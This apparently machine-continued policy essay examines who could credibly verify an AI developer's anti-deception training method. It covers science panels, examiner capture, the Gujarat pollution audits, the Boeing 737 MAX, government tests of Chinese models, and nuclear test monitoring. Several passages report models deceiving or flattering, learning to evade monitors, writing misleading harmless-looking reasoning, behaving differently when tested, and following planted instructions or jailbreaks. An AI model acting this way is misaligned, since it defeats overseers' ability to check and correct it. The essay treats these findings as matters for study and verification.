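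Governments back the report mainly by nominating an adviser. The 2026 list of backers includes China, India, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second. The lack of American backing is a serious gap for a dispute between A and B, because by the report's count American developers made nearly two thirds of 2024's notable models.

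The writers can also publish quickly. The first edition appeared in January 2025. By October parts of it were out of date, and Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they were issuing an interim update. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, 2025) followed a month later and covered technical safeguards and risk management, the subject closest to A's method.

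### What the 2026 edition found about safeguards

The usual way to make a model helpful and harmless is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the highly rated ones. Bengio and colleagues find that this method teaches good behaviour effectively, but that people's approval is a flawed guide to what is good. A model trained too heavily to win approval may flatter or deceive. In one experiment they cite, human feedback made models better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers correct more often.

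Their findings on methods like A's are less encouraging. Early attempts have reduced, but not eliminated, behaviour that evades oversight. Penalising such behaviour can backfire, because the model may learn to get past the monitor instead of doing what its developer wanted. People can spot misleading behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but a model trained to produce harmless-looking reasoning can learn to mislead.

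Safeguards against misuse have improved more visibly. Attacks that trick a model into breaking its rules succeed less often than before, but still fairly often. One public project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Almost all developers use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and then train it to resist, but they can only train against failures for which they have examples.

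Mathematical proofs of safety would give stronger assurance, but nobody can yet apply them to large models, and they assume that testing conditions match real use. Bengio and colleagues conclude that computer scientists can't give robust, quantifiable assurances that a system will avoid a specific harmful behaviour, though engineers in mature safety-critical industries often must give such assurances. By that standard, nobody can yet issue the certificate described earlier, which caps lies at 1%, except as a statement about test results.

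A minister could learn a good deal from this chapter, but it would be less useful for settling an argument, because the writers describe each safeguard in ordinary words such as "effective" and "imperfect" and don't rate the evidence on a fixed scale. In the summary table, they call monitoring a model's internal computations an efficient way to detect deception, then write in the next sentence that current methods lack robustness and reliability. Both statements can be true, but people on opposite sides of an argument could each quote one accurately. Ratings like the IPCC's would have made this harder.

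### The UN's panel

The United Nations gave governments a role in choosing the members of its panel. More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, and three UN bodies reviewed them: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's office for digital technologies. Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the 40 people chosen will serve for three years.

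The General Assembly appointed the UN AI panel's members on 12 February 2026. The United States had asked for a recorded vote, and UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* notes an objection that the panel's mandate went too far. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). Russia, China and European countries voted in favour.

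The panel has very wide political support, but not from the country with the most leading developers. An American company that disliked a finding could point to its government's vote, while a company elsewhere would find it harder to call the panel partisan.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026, a few days before a UN conference on AI governance in Geneva. The report's central warning is that safeguards can't keep pace with growing AI capabilities. The panel covers seven broad areas, from education and economics to human rights, and safeguards are only part of one of them. Its next annual report is due in time for a second conference in May 2027. Before then it may publish shorter briefs on fast-moving issues, and one of these could suit a question about a family of alignment techniques.

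The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report reach similar conclusions about safeguards, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because they draw on much of the same research. Bengio also signed the message that accompanied the UN panel's report, together with the journalist Maria Ressa.

### Where AI differs from climate

Climate research changes slowly enough for the IPCC's timetable, but governments still quarrel over that timetable. In late 2025 they again failed to agree on when the next reports should appear (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025). Some wanted the reports in time for a 2028 review of the Paris Agreement, and others wanted longer to read the drafts. The two main review rounds alone normally take sixteen weeks, and an AI developer might release a new model in that time.

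A faster panel's findings can also go out of date. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour. By December the strongest models were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anyone still relying on the February figure would have badly underestimated them, even though the writers had made no mistake.

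The IPCC's rules for correcting errors cover only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. If B tried A's method a month after a report came out and it failed, B would have to wait for the next report.

Findings about techniques probably stay useful longer than findings about capabilities. The discovery that penalising a model can teach it to hide its behaviour has been useful for several generations of models. A panel could keep up if it limited itself to conclusions like this and left the numbers to testers, but A and B are arguing about a number.

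Private evidence is a bigger obstacle than speed. Public agencies gather most of the world's climate data, and anyone can check a temperature record. Bengio and colleagues point out that AI developers keep private much of what they know about their training data, the safety problems that arose during development and their models' results on internal tests. Outsiders can't easily produce their own evidence either, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

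In the report's reference list, an asterisk marks work that comes mainly from AI companies. Four of the five works cited in the summary table's entry on monitoring a model's written reasoning have one. These works may all be excellent, but the panel is assessing the companies' safeguards largely on evidence from the companies themselves.

The IPCC's rules on sources would suit an AI panel badly. Authors may use industry reports if they check the quality, but may not use blogs, where AI developers publish much of their research. A panel following these rules could cite a result from a technical report but not from a blog post with the same numbers. Authors who rely on unpublished material must also hand over a copy, which reviewers can ask to see. On an AI panel, a reviewer might be an engineer at a competitor of the developer that supplied the material, so the developer would have good reason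 to send nothing. The panel could instead cite an examiner such as METR, which has seen confidential material and published its conclusions, but both the panel and the competitor would then depend on METR's judgment.

The third difference is that alignment has no settled theory. Physicists worked out in the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, long before anyone could measure the warming. Ice cores, satellites and computer models have since supported the same account, largely independently. The ozone panels, discussed in a later section, could rely on well-understood chemistry. For alignment, Bengio and colleagues report that researchers can't yet reliably train models to behave as intended or explain why they produce particular outputs. Six successful tests of A's method would still lack an explanation, and all six might share the same flaw.

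Under the IPCC's guidance, authors should not assign a level of confidence when scientists poorly understand the processes behind a variable or can't measure it. They should instead describe the evidence and how much scientists agree, and explain what the answer depends on. A model's honesty when it detects no sign of a test is very hard to measure, so a panel that followed the guidance strictly probably could not assign a confidence level to the question B cares about most.

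A panel on AI alignment would not necessarily be premature. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC expected that it would take at least a decade to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally in observations. Five years later it judged that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on the climate. With both judgments on record, people could see how the evidence had changed. The IPCC's working group on mitigation, which relies heavily on economics and political science, is perhaps a better model for alignment than the one on physics. In the 2007 assessment it used only the terms for evidence and agreement, because it thought they suited its subjects better.

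### Proposals that adapt the model

Proposals for an IPCC for AI long predate the current panels. In 2018, Canada and France announced an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modeled on the IPCC. It became the Global Partnership on AI, which started work in 2020 and focused more on running joint projects than on assessing research. In October 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* for an independent, expert-led body that would tell governments what AI can do and what is coming. A skeptic might question a panel designed by people from the industry, but would also want the regular, impartial assessments they were asking for.

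*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) is an early proposal from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In it, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argue that no single institution can lead the world to scientific agreement on AI's risks. A body that every government accepts is likely to be slow and political, while a fast, independent one will have trouble winning governments' acceptance. They therefore favour more than one process, in which the UN would use its broad membership and independent scientists would continue the work begun at the 2023 Bletchley summit.

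Governments have ended up with roughly this arrangement, which is sensible for general advice. But neither body has a procedure for handling evidence that developers keep private, so a panel that wanted to assess alignment techniques would need to add one. It could publish a list of what it needs from any developer that wants its method assessed, such as the number of failed attempts and the results for copies of the model without the method applied. It couldn't force a developer to answer, but it could report that the developer had declined and lower its rating of the evidence accordingly.

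Such a panel should publish comments, record dissent and use separate scales for confidence and likelihood, as the IPCC does. These practices take little effort and would help in any dispute. Line-by-line approval by governments is harder to judge because it would slow the panel down and invite deletions, but it might be the only way to get the American government to endorse a finding. A possible compromise is to let governments approve the questions and leave the answers to the scientists.

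### What a panel could write about A's method

At the start of the dispute, A has published one comparison on its own tasks, and nobody has repeated it. A panel could conclude only that there is limited evidence that the method lowers measured lying. It couldn't confirm that the rate fell from 8% to under 1%, because it would have no way to check A's figures.

A panel reviewing training against deception as a family of techniques might find, with medium confidence, that it lowers the deception researchers can measure. The panel could add that such training sometimes teaches models to evade monitoring, that evidence on real use is limited, and that specialists disagree about how much of the improvement comes from models recognising that they are being tested. A developer could use these findings to decide whether to trial the method, but not whether to retrain its models.

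The panel could also say what evidence would raise its rating. For A's method, the trial outlined earlier, on B's own models, would be a good start.

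## Who pays, appoints and directs the examiners

To test developer A's method on developer B's models, someone would have to pay for the trial, pick the team and decide when to publish. If A did all three, B would probably discount a favourable result, however honest the team was. If A's government did all three, developers in other countries would have much the same doubt.

They would fear capture, in which a body's judgments come to favour a company, industry or government that it should judge independently. Capture can happen without anyone lying, because testing a model for deception involves dozens of defensible choices, such as which tasks to use and how to grade a vague answer. An examiner who makes each choice slightly in A's favour can change a borderline result considerably.

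### The parts of independence

An examiner can be independent in some respects and dependent in others.

| Part | How a developer could alter the verdict | How a government could alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Rehire the examiner only after a good result | Cut the budget after an unwelcome finding |
| Appointments | Choose a team known to be lenient | Replace the director |
| Choice of questions | Agree only to tasks that its model handles well | Order tests of foreign models but not domestic ones |
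| Control of publication | Keep bad results confidential | Hold back results that embarrass a domestic company |
| Staff careers | Offer jobs to friendly examiners | Promote staff whose findings suit ministers |

A developer's interest is usually easy to guess. A wants its method to pass, and B may want it to fail. A government's interest is harder to guess because it depends on whose model the examiner is testing and what ministers want to argue at the time. Protecting an examiner from capture by developers or by government can expose it to capture by the other. Public money, for example, makes an examiner independent of A but dependent on ministers.

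Whoever controls publication can mislead people even if every examiner is honest. Suppose a developer commissions three separate tests, each with an even chance of favouring its method. It has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of getting at least one favourable result, which it can publish while withholding any unfavourable ones.

The AI developer OpenAI influenced what the research group Epoch AI told the public about FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that Epoch built with OpenAI's money. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, acknowledged in January 2025 that Epoch's contract had kept it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which gave it an opportunity to inflate its scores. Nobody has shown that it did so, and Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train on that material.

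The best evidence on how job prospects affect examiners' decisions comes from patent examiners, who also judge companies' technical claims. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Those patents also tended to be of lower quality, as measured by later citations. AI institutes recruit from developers, and their staff can go back, so they face the same temptation to favor a future employer. Nobody has done a comparable study of AI examiners, and there may be too few of them for one.

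### The Gujarat experiment

A second measurement of the same thing can help show that an examiner's tie has changed a verdict. The economists Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues obtained thousands of such measurements in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom each factory chose and paid. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes how the team and the state's pollution regulator changed this arrangement for about half the eligible plants in two regions.

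The old system already had safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years and could lose them for an inaccurate report. They could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But the price of an audit was often lower than the cost of taking the samples, so some auditors were probably not taking them all.

The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the new arrangement, and the other 240 kept the old one. For the first group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool. The other plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Staff from engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose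 readings were closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old arrangement. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants as emitting between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

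The new arrangement cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them. This makes it unlikely that the drop came from more honest firms signing up for the new scheme.

About six months after the last audits, plants with the new arrangement polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than plants in the comparison group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, but the share of readings within the limit barely rose. The size of the average reduction also depends on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard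 deviations.

The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Auditors' reported readings jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomly assigned groups.

### What would carry over to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund, and the fund could set a fee that covers the work. Random assignment is harder because it needs a pool of competent examiners. In the first year, 42 audit firms worked at the Gujarat plants, but few organisations can test a leading model for deception, and some may already be working for the developer being examined.

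Spot checks are also weaker when each examiner does few tests. An audit team in Gujarat could take up to 15 plants a year. If a team falsified all 15 audits and inspectors repeated one audit in five at random, they would have a 96% chance of repeating at least one of the false audits. If an AI examiner falsified reports on three models in a year, the chance would be 49%. To match the 96% chance, a scheme for AI would have to repeat most of the tests.

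A model is in one way easier to remeasure than a factory, because a second team can run the same tasks on the same version, whereas a factory might turn its boilers down on the day of a second visit. But the colleges measured the pollution itself, while a model that recognises tests could behave differently during them and mislead both teams.

Copying the accuracy bonus would be risky for the same reason. Gujarat's formula rewarded auditors for matching the repeat reading, so an examiner paid this way would lose money for finding a lie that the second team had missed. It would be better for the fund to include some models trained to lie among the real ones and pay examiners according to how many of these they catch. This would at least show whether an examiner was making a serious effort.

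The plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them. The European Commission can restrict a dangerous AI model's access to the market, but a developer whose alignment technique didn't work might face no penalty if its model otherwise seemed safe.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

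Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution but often didn't do it honestly. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a different problem with the Boeing 737 MAX, because Boeing held much of the knowledge the agency needed. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

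American law lets the FAA delegate safety work to a manufacturer's employees, who act on the FAA's behalf while the company pays them. Under an older system, the FAA appointed such engineers individually, but from 2009 Boeing selected and managed its own. According to the House transport committee's report *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of them.

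With so few staff, the FAA could examine only some parts of the aircraft itself, and it relied on Boeing to explain what was new. Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an existing system, then made it more powerful during development. The Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this change but key certification engineers did not. Those engineers therefore couldn't question Boeing about it. *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently how Boeing proposed to certify it.

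Boeing controlled these engineers' pay and careers, so it could influence them, and the House committee found evidence that it did. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the engineers who responded reported possible undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. Several of the engineers acting for the FAA knew about this, but none of them told the agency. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists after Boeing objected.

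An AI institute could become dependent in a similar way. If nobody on its staff had trained a large model, it would need A to rerun the training and explain which differences between versions matter. An outside examiner can do better by asking detailed questions, as METR did about Anthropic's training in 2025.

Engineers on loan from AI developers would be in a similar position to the Boeing engineers who check the company's aircraft on the FAA's behalf, so an institute could let them advise but not grade. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each engineer whom aircraft makers select for this work. That gives the regulator a say in their appointment, but the company still pays them.

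### New orders for the institutes

Governments have openly changed what their institutes work on. When the British government renamed its institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to carry out cyberattacks or help make weapons, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

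He seems to have been largely right about disputes over deception. The institute has since published its studies of sabotage and its tests of GPT-6 Astra, which embarrassed an American developer. In July 2025, it also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose backers included Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Their contributions give both companies a chance to influence which alignment questions get funded, though there is no evidence that they have done so. The institute has no statutory basis, so a minister could change its priorities again without asking Parliament.

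The American changes went further. In March 2025, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of the institute's research partners, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI that June, he said that "censorship and regulations" had been used under the guise of national security. In July, the president's AI policy, *America's AI Action Plan*, directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

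This is clear evidence that politicians chose the questions. It doesn't show that CAISI's answers are wrong, because an honest scientist can answer a question that a politician picked. But if CAISI tests only one side's models for propaganda, it can publish a series of accurate reports that together mislead people.

### American tests of Chinese models

The first major result of that order was NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released in September 2025. CAISI tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

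The best American model did better than the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. When CAISI planted malicious instructions in what agents read, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as leading American ones to follow them. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its rules, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

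Eric Hartford, who develops open AI models, called the evaluation political in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025). He objected that CAISI had found no backdoors or data theft and had presented ordinary weaknesses as a threat. His first point is fair, but CAISI's summary doesn't accuse DeepSeek of planting anything. An agent that hands over a user's password is dangerous even if its developer meant no harm.

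The findings also differ in how much they depend on CAISI's choices. The jailbreak gap of 86 points is far too large for a change in prompt wording to explain, though it could shrink with a less familiar jailbreak, because American developers may have trained their models to resist the common ones. The cost comparison depends much more on which models CAISI chose. CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, but the supporting figure comes from a single pair of models. One American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.

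The propaganda test is the most one-sided. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models. CAISI's list of findings includes no equivalent test for American government narratives. The result is probably right, and DeepSeek's users would want to know it, but the president's plan had already determined that CAISI would look for Chinese government propaganda.

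Lutnick went well beyond the measurements when he said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI had written that the models' shortcomings "may pose a risk". Both statements appear in the same NIST announcement, so a reader could easily mistake Lutnick's opinion for the scientists' finding.

Anyone who doubted the findings could check some of them, because DeepSeek lets people download its models and some of the benchmarks are public. This is the closest equivalent in AI testing to Gujarat's repeat checks. Outsiders could not repeat the tests that used private benchmarks.

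The next year, CAISI worked with the UK institute on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 is a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a software flaw and measures how often it can turn the flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to Shen (2026) in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

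Involving a second government was an improvement, though Britain is a close American ally and China would hardly consider it neutral. Readers learned the score of a named Chinese model but only an average for its unnamed American rivals. An outsider therefore can't repeat the comparison, and the average may hide large differences between the American models. There may be good security reasons for leaving out their names.

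Bias is hard to infer from the direction of this result, because a low hacking score supports the view that American AI is ahead but also makes Kimi K3 look less dangerous. A government that wanted to scare people away from Chinese models might have preferred a high score.

Other American politicians describe Chinese models differently from Lutnick, so there is no single official line for CAISI to follow. In November 2026, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) named cost and "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies were adopting them. This doesn't prove CAISI wrong, because the models had changed in the intervening year and the committee was comparing them with American models that companies can download.

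The committee also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. The concern is reasonable for any model that can recognise a test, but a politician who applies it only to Chinese models can dismiss any clean result those models get, however careful the testers were.

### Paying and licensing private evaluators

Private evaluators have weaker ties to ministers but closer ties to developers. METR has accepted free use of developers' models but does not take payment from them for its evaluations. This avoids the problem of repeat fees, but METR still needs access, which a developer can withdraw. The relationship is also becoming closer, as Anthropic now gives a METR team "employee-like access" to evaluate the safety of its systems.

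Such access would let METR see much more of what A's critics want checked, but it might also make METR's staff more sympathetic to the people they work beside. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Their own results are more hopeful, since the same Gujarat audit firms reported more honestly when someone other than the client assigned and paid them. METR also has a record of disagreeing with Anthropic, including its published view that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold, which is some evidence against capture so far.

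The EU's AI Act requires members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers and to publish a declaration of their interests. These rules address appointments, but a member may still hope for a job at a provider later.

American lawmakers are considering rules for private evaluators, and on 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could accept payment from a developer as long as it did not depend on the result. They would have to report an imminent risk to the department within 72 hours, which would stop a developer from keeping the worst findings secret.

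The ban on payment by result is worth having, but it would not remove the most important incentive, because an evaluator paid the same fee for a pass or a fail could still expect the developer to hire someone more lenient next time. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Hashim quotes the lawyer Charlie Bullock, who expects auditors to compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Gujarat's cheap audits under the old system suggest that this fear is realistic.

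The main alternative is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee the verifiers, according to Rep. Trahan's office (*FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists rules the Under Secretary would have to write, including those on conflicts of interest, funding disclosure and loss of a licence.

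| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Anthropic's draft bill | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the examiner | The plant | A random draw | The developer | Licensed verifiers compete |
| Payment | From the plant, at a price they agree | From a central pool, at a flat fee | From the developer if it wishes, but not by result | Subject to rules on conflicts and funding |
| Entry to the market | Certificate | Certificate | Registration and self-certification | Licence |
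| Main check on quality | Possible loss of certificate | Surprise repeat of a fifth of readings | None set by the department | Possible loss of licence |

The table suggests that the threat of losing a licence may do little to keep verifiers strict under the FRONTIER Act, a weakness its supporters tend to overlook. Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for letting verifiers compete and letting the government revoke a licence when their work "does not hold up in the field". Gujarat's regulator could also punish bad auditors, but almost a third of readings were still false. The threat did little because nobody regularly repeated the measurements. If a verifier was lenient about rare and serious kinds of deception, real use might not expose it for years.

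Paying a government institute to do all the tests would avoid competition for customers. But the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for licensed private verifiers because the necessary tests don't exist yet, and several organisations would probably develop them faster than one. That is a good reason to have several verifiers, but someone other than the developer could choose among them.

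Lawmakers also have to decide how often to test and who is liable for mistakes. Under a Massachusetts proposal, developers would hire evaluators every four months, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Frequent tests suit models that change quickly, but they would also give developers three chances a year to drop an evaluator. An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan protected verifiers from some lawsuits, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Such protection would make it easier for verifiers to fail a rich developer's model, but it would also reduce their legal risk if they passed one carelessly.

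Anthropic's draft shows a developer trying to shape the rules for its own examiners, but Congress has not adopted it. The draft is also weaker than the company's public position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which asks governments and industry to set standards for evaluators and make sure they are funded. In a reply to critics quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, said the draft didn't include everything the company would like to see in law. He promised to make it clearer that states could keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, pointing out that an evaluator picked by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

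Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. If so, it had some reason to worry, since the government had already made it suspend access to one of its models. The FRONTIER Act would give much more control over evaluators to an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary. A secretary could use decisions about licences to help a favoured company or punish another. This is only an opportunity for influence, but Lutnick's use of the DeepSeek results makes it hard to dismiss.

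Congress could reduce the danger by giving the Under Secretary a fixed term and requiring published reasons for every licence decision. The Under Secretary would still need a way to find out which verifiers were lenient. Surprise repeat tests and planted models would help, but both would need a budget that neither the developers nor the Commerce Secretary could cut after a bad result.

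## When rivals have accepted a scientific body's verdict

Good rules on money and appointments would make an examiner easier to trust, but developer B could still reject its verdict. Rivals in other fields have had to decide whether to accept a verdict, sometimes with far more at stake than a delayed product. The histories of nuclear testing, cryptography, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and hormones in beef are useful here. For each, it helps to ask what was in dispute, who judged it, what the rivals could check for themselves, what they stood to lose by accepting the verdict, and whether the verdict held.

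### Detecting nuclear tests

In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union were considering a ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans wanted to be sure they could catch any cheating. Tests in the air or the ocean were easy to detect, but deep underground tests were harder because from a distance they look much like small earthquakes. President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, objected that experts couldn't settle a political question, but he gave in, and experts from eight countries met in Geneva that summer.

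The delegations had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton American test Rainier. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the bargaining. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events the size of a one-kiloton explosion. The British suggested 160 to 170 posts, which they expected to identify 90% of events at five kilotons, and both sides accepted. The two sides did not agree on who would decide whether to inspect a suspicious site.

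The agreement lasted less than five months. The United States set off more underground explosions in October 1958, and in January its negotiators announced that the 90% threshold would be closer to 20 kilotons than five. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the new data. Barth writes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that when the scientists met again in November 1959, they disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and statistics.

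The Americans and Soviets disagreed about how to convert an explosion's yield *Y*, in kilotons, into a seismic magnitude *M*. The Americans fitted the readings with *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*, and the Soviets with *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. For one kiloton, the two formulas differ by about half a unit of magnitude, but small earthquakes are so common that the Americans expected 25,000 a year that monitors could confuse with explosions, while the Soviets' final figure was 3,000. The Soviets had left out stations at distances where seismic waves arrive weakly, and the Americans had kept them. A seismologist could defend either choice, and each delegation made the one that suited its government.

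Later measurements matched neither formula. Richards and Zavales give a 1981 formula for the Nevada test site that puts a one-kiloton explosion at magnitude 3.92, about halfway between the two. A 1992 formula for the main Soviet site gives 4.45, which would have made tests there easier to detect than even the Soviets had argued. The comparison is rough because the magnitude scales may not match exactly. American pessimism did more damage. In 1959 the US Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s it was clear that the true number was about zero.

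The Americans also presented a theory that a bomb set off in a huge cavity would shake the ground up to 300 times less. Albert Latter, who opposed a test ban, and Hans Bethe, who supported one, both defended it, so support for this argument, at least, did not depend on wanting or opposing a ban. The Soviets eventually accepted the theory but doubted that it would work in practice. American experiments with chemical explosives in 1960 generally supported it, though the reduction was smaller. Evaluation awareness is a similar problem for A's method, because only experiments can show how much it matters.

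The 1959 meeting ended with separate American, British and Soviet statements. The 1963 treaty therefore did not ban underground tests, and countries carried out more than 1,500 of them over the next three decades. The failure to agree also led the American government to raise its funding for pure seismology from about $0.7 million a year to roughly the $18 million that an expert panel recommended. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring was as good as the United States had wanted in 1963.

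A later body, the Group of Scientific Experts, began with trials instead of a verdict. The Conference of the Committee on Disarmament set it up on 22 July 1976 at Sweden's proposal, according to Console's *The GSE Story*. Members from both blocs designed a network, connected their countries' seismic stations to it and ran it in three large trials, which began in 1984, 1991 and 1995. Each government could compare the shared results with its own records. Diplomats negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty could then base its monitoring system on one that had already run. *Monitoring a CTBT* (1996), from the Norwegian seismic research centre NORSAR, drew lessons from the third trial for that purpose.

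The treaty's staff collect and analyse data but do not rule on whether a country has cheated. Governments decide that, and an on-site inspection needs 30 votes from the 51-member Executive Council. Agreeing on the monitoring did not lead countries to agree on the ban. *30 years later* (Hall, 2026) recounts that the negotiations ended in August 1996 without unanimity. The treaty is still not in force because the United States and China, among others, have not ratified it.

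The monitoring system works well enough that nobody seriously disputes its detection of North Korea's six announced tests, but very small or muffled explosions remain contentious. On 30 September 2026 the United States blew up conventional explosives in a tunnel to imitate a muffled nuclear test. Trevithick (2026) reports in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the aim was to get better at detecting such tests, which China is alleged to conduct in secret.

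### An open contest and a suspect standard

Cryptographers have a much better record of accepting a rival's work, and the clearest example comes from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. In 1997 NIST invited proposals for a cipher (a method of scrambling data with a secret key) to replace an ageing American one. Designers had to publish their ciphers and let anyone use the winner royalty-free. NIST drew up its criteria from public comments before it saw the entries.

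Teams from 12 countries submitted 15 ciphers, and in 1999 NIST chose five finalists. Two came from IBM and RSA Laboratories, both prominent in American computing. Rival teams then tried to break each other's designs. The team behind the finalist Twofish, for example, published attacks on weakened versions of Rijndael, another finalist, designed by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Nobody broke any of the five at full strength.

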